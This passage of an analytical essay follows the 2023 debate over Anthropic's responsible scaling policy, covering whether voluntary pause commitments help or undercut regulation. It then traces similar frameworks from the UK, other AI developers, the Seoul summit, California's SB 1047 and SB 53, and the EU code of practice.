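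Scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky because people who rejected his view of the risk could still support them. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched, or who mainly wants the US to stay ahead of other countries, can agree that a developer should pause if its model shows certain dangerous abilities. Agreeing to this doesn't commit anyone to the view that those abilities are the only good reason to pause. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needed preparation, since people could revise the conditions for pausing later.

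He acknowledged that governments might treat the policies as sufficient, but thought the risk was fairly low. If strict regulation had strong political support, governments would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If it didn't, the policies would be much better than nothing.

This argument assumes that the policies don't affect the level of political support, but Wasil thought they did. He wrote that the odds of meaningful regulation "are not independent of our actions", and that a moratorium became less realistic each time groups like Anthropic and ARC Evals called it unrealistic.

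Whether voluntary policies do more good than harm depends heavily on their quality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 80% and has a 30% chance of passing. If voluntary policies would cut the risk by 20% if the law didn't pass, they are worth having unless they reduce its chance of passing to below about 7%. If they would cut the risk by only 5%, that threshold rises to about 25%. Christiano thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. Wasil thought that estimate was crazy and considered Anthropic's promises close to the bare minimum, so it isn't surprising that he worried much more than Christiano did about a small loss of political support.

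### Amodei's prototype

In his remarks for the November summit, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei said that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He didn't want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He hoped that companies would refine the general idea while governments took the best parts of each policy and built testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

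Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, called this a very helpful clarification. He thought much of the recent criticism had assumed that the policies would replace regulation, in which case they could be empty promises. He saw "a much stronger case for them being valuable" as prototypes. But if no government turns the prototype into law, the public is left with the voluntary policy, whatever Anthropic intended.

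Mowshowitz thought Amodei's statement was a huge step in the right direction, and wanted Anthropic to say the same in the policy and in all its dealings with governments. Before the statement, he thought, Anthropic had coupled the policy with attempts to make people who wanted stronger action look extreme. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave an example from a podcast on 6 October, less than a month before the summit. Amodei had described an indefinite or temporary pause as one of two extreme positions. He had some sympathy for it, but said it "doesn't make much sense to me either".

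### The actual policy and the ideal one

Wasil feared that policymakers would hear about an ideal scaling policy and credit Anthropic's policy with its strengths. He said an ideal policy would name the company's tests, the scores at which it would stop, and the safeguards it would then use, with reasons to expect those safeguards to work. He thought Anthropic had mostly promised to improve its security and work out the rest later.

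Another commenter objected that writing the ideal policy was an unsolved problem, and that neither Wasil nor anyone else could do much better than Anthropic. Wasil doubted this, but mainly answered that if nobody could write a good enough policy, governments needed to hear that. He wanted the policy's supporters to say plainly that voluntary commitments were insufficient, and to press for chip monitoring, emergency powers and new international institutions. Hubinger agreed that such measures would be great, and said he had never meant that scaling policies were enough on their own.

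Campos expected AI companies to lobby hard for a weak version of scaling policies, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation or help foreign rivals. He thought policymakers would struggle to tell a weak version from an ambitious one, because the difference lay in the details and nobody had quantified the risk. They would probably choose the weak version, he thought, since it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress.

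### Compromise and extinction

Karnofsky had called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who disagreed with him. Campos pointed out that many people who were more worried than Karnofsky didn't accept the compromise. Karnofsky explained that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because agreeing with them was most likely to lead to progress.

A forum commenter called aysja objected to compromise itself, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes approvingly. She argued that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many of your limbs they may take. Mowshowitz himself argued that a compromise is good only if it gets good results, and that one that reliably misses the warning signs doesn't.

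The analogy is less decisive than it sounds, because refusing to negotiate only helps if you have another way to stop the attacker, and in autumn 2023 the people who wanted a halt had no government ready to impose one. But aysja was right that adding precautions doesn't always reduce risk steadily. If a state can still steal a dangerous model after security improves, the improvement may have achieved very little.

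Soares, writing for MIRI, wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He thought asking companies for safety policies was useful, but much less important than other government measures, such as limiting the computing power companies may use, monitoring chips and halting the development of better ones. He also proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate the danger from each company. In principle, the company would then owe the people it endangered an immediate payment, like an insurance premium.

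Soares also asked what would happen if the tests worked and the leading companies announced that they couldn't proceed safely, but smaller research groups were not far behind. A policy that binds one company can't solve that problem, and he hadn't seen a government plan for it either.

Soares considered a rule, much like Hubinger's final step, that would require developers to show they understand their models before scaling further. He doubted that a regulator could enforce it, and he didn't want it if it would interfere with a complete halt, which he thought it might. Hubinger thought such a rule was the most likely way to get a halt.

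### Whether governments would get another chance

Hubinger told Campos that the existing policies were insufficient, but that adopting them would make it easier to get better rules later. He suspected that Campos expected AI to become dangerous too quickly for governments to revise their laws. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic impact to create new opportunities for legislation in quick succession.

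A commenter under Christiano's post explained this view of politics more fully, calling it a mistake to treat political influence as a limited resource that a weak law would use up. The commenter argued that governments can always change their minds, new leaders like to pass new laws, and giving an existing regulator more tasks is much easier than abolishing it.

Wasil thought the opportunity was more limited. He believed the UK government wanted to show voters that it was serious about AI, and that a mild proposal from the companies might satisfy it.

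The commenter's best argument applies only after a government has passed a law. A regulator is hard to get rid of because it has staff, powers and a budget. A voluntary policy creates none of these and is easier to change, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its own.

### What governments and other developers did next

| Development | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UK government paper, October 2023 | Set risk thresholds and safeguards in advance, and prepare to pause | None |
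| OpenAI's framework, December 2023, and Google DeepMind's, May 2024 | Test for listed dangerous capabilities and respond with safeguards | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Follow a written safety protocol, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Would have been binding |
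| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Define levels of risk in advance, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Binding |

All of these resemble Anthropic's policy, and all came after it. That isn't enough to show that the policy influenced them.

#### The UK paper

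Anthropic's policy had little time to shape the UK request, because the Technology Secretary wrote to the companies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published it. Anthropic had answered by 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). ARC Evals had been developing the idea for longer, so it is at least as likely a source for "responsible capability scaling". The UK government said only that it had worked with companies, academics and civil society.

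UK officials went further than Anthropic on three points, rather than proposing the weak version Campos had feared they would simply adopt. Their paper suggested thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It also suggested that developers reassess the remaining risk after adding safeguards, and tell the government whenever a model reached a threshold. These suggestions met several of Campos's complaints.

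But the government stressed that it wasn't mandating any of this. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, called responsible capability scaling something that several developers were "already putting into action", though only Anthropic had published such a policy at the time. This is a small example of the undeserved credit Wasil was worried about.

Blaming Anthropic for the lack of a UK law would be unfair, because the government had already chosen a light approach in a March 2023 white paper, six months before the policy appeared. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

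In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz still called the push for company policies "an excellent development", because people could now see how responsible each company was and press for improvements or government action.

#### The other developers

The evidence of influence on other companies is stronger, but much of it points to ARC Evals, now METR, as the source. OpenAI knew of the idea by the time of the summit, where it explained why it was using a different name, and in 2026 it acknowledged METR's proposal as an influence. Google DeepMind described its first framework as informed by the wider conversation about responsible capability scaling. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter of METR said he thought "responsible scaling policy" was the first phrase for the concept, and credited METR with the initial formulation.

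*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) found that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies had similar "bones". This might be because the other two companies copied Anthropic, or because all three drew on METR. Anthropic showed that a leading developer could publish such a policy and stay in business. That probably made it easier for the others to publish theirs, but direct evidence of this is hard to find.

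At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. On paper, this is the consensus on conditional pausing that Karnofsky had hoped for, though each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains why. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which lets the company go ahead in some cases partly because its rivals pose similar risks.

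METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before that version appeared, lists twelve developers with published policies. Ten of the sixteen developers that signed at Seoul are on the list, or about 63%, which is less than the 80% in Hubinger's example.

After the Seoul summit, one forum writer complained that people paid almost no attention to what scaling policies contained or whether the companies were following them. Another thought that governments working from first principles might well produce something stronger than a law based on these policies.

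#### California and the European Union

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to make large AI developers in the US follow written safety protocols. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for substantial amendments, including one to remove the state's power to enforce standards before harm occurred. Lawmakers accepted some of its requests, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

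Campos was right that companies would lobby against strict rules, and Anthropic did ask for a weaker bill. But the main opponents wanted no bill at all and didn't propose a diluted scaling policy instead. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He didn't argue that the companies' voluntary policies made a law unnecessary, so the veto isn't good evidence that those policies replaced regulation.

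Anthropic's policy can't have prompted the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the European Parliament had called for rules on general-purpose models by June 2023. The policy is more likely to have affected the code of practice, which independent experts drafted to explain how developers could comply with the Act. Under the code, as under a scaling policy, developers are expected to set levels of risk in advance and link them to safeguards. They are also expected to search systematically for risks and decide explicitly whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is closer to the standard risk management Campos wanted. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

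SB 53 provides the best evidence for Hubinger's theory. California's legislature wrote in the law that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough, so it made publication compulsory. A forum commenter had described this process after Seoul with the example of badly run water companies that sign a voluntary agreement to assess the risk of sewage spills. The next year, the commenter wrote, the government can keep the same requirement but make the companies publish the results, and dare them to back out.

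SB 53 also supports Campos's view, because it requires little that the leading companies hadn't already promised. Each developer writes its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law never requires a pause. Anthropic endorsed the bill, then wrote a separate document to comply with it, so the scaling policy remained voluntary. The law didn't prevent the company from dropping its unilateral commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

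In early 2025, the reviewer of Hubinger's post doubted that scaling policies would soon become durable law for US companies and thought the EU had little leverage over them. California passed SB 53 later that year, so Hubinger was right that governments would get more chances. But he had also expected each success to lead to something stronger. The California bill that failed in 2024 would have stopped companies from releasing some dangerous models, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their own rules and follow them.
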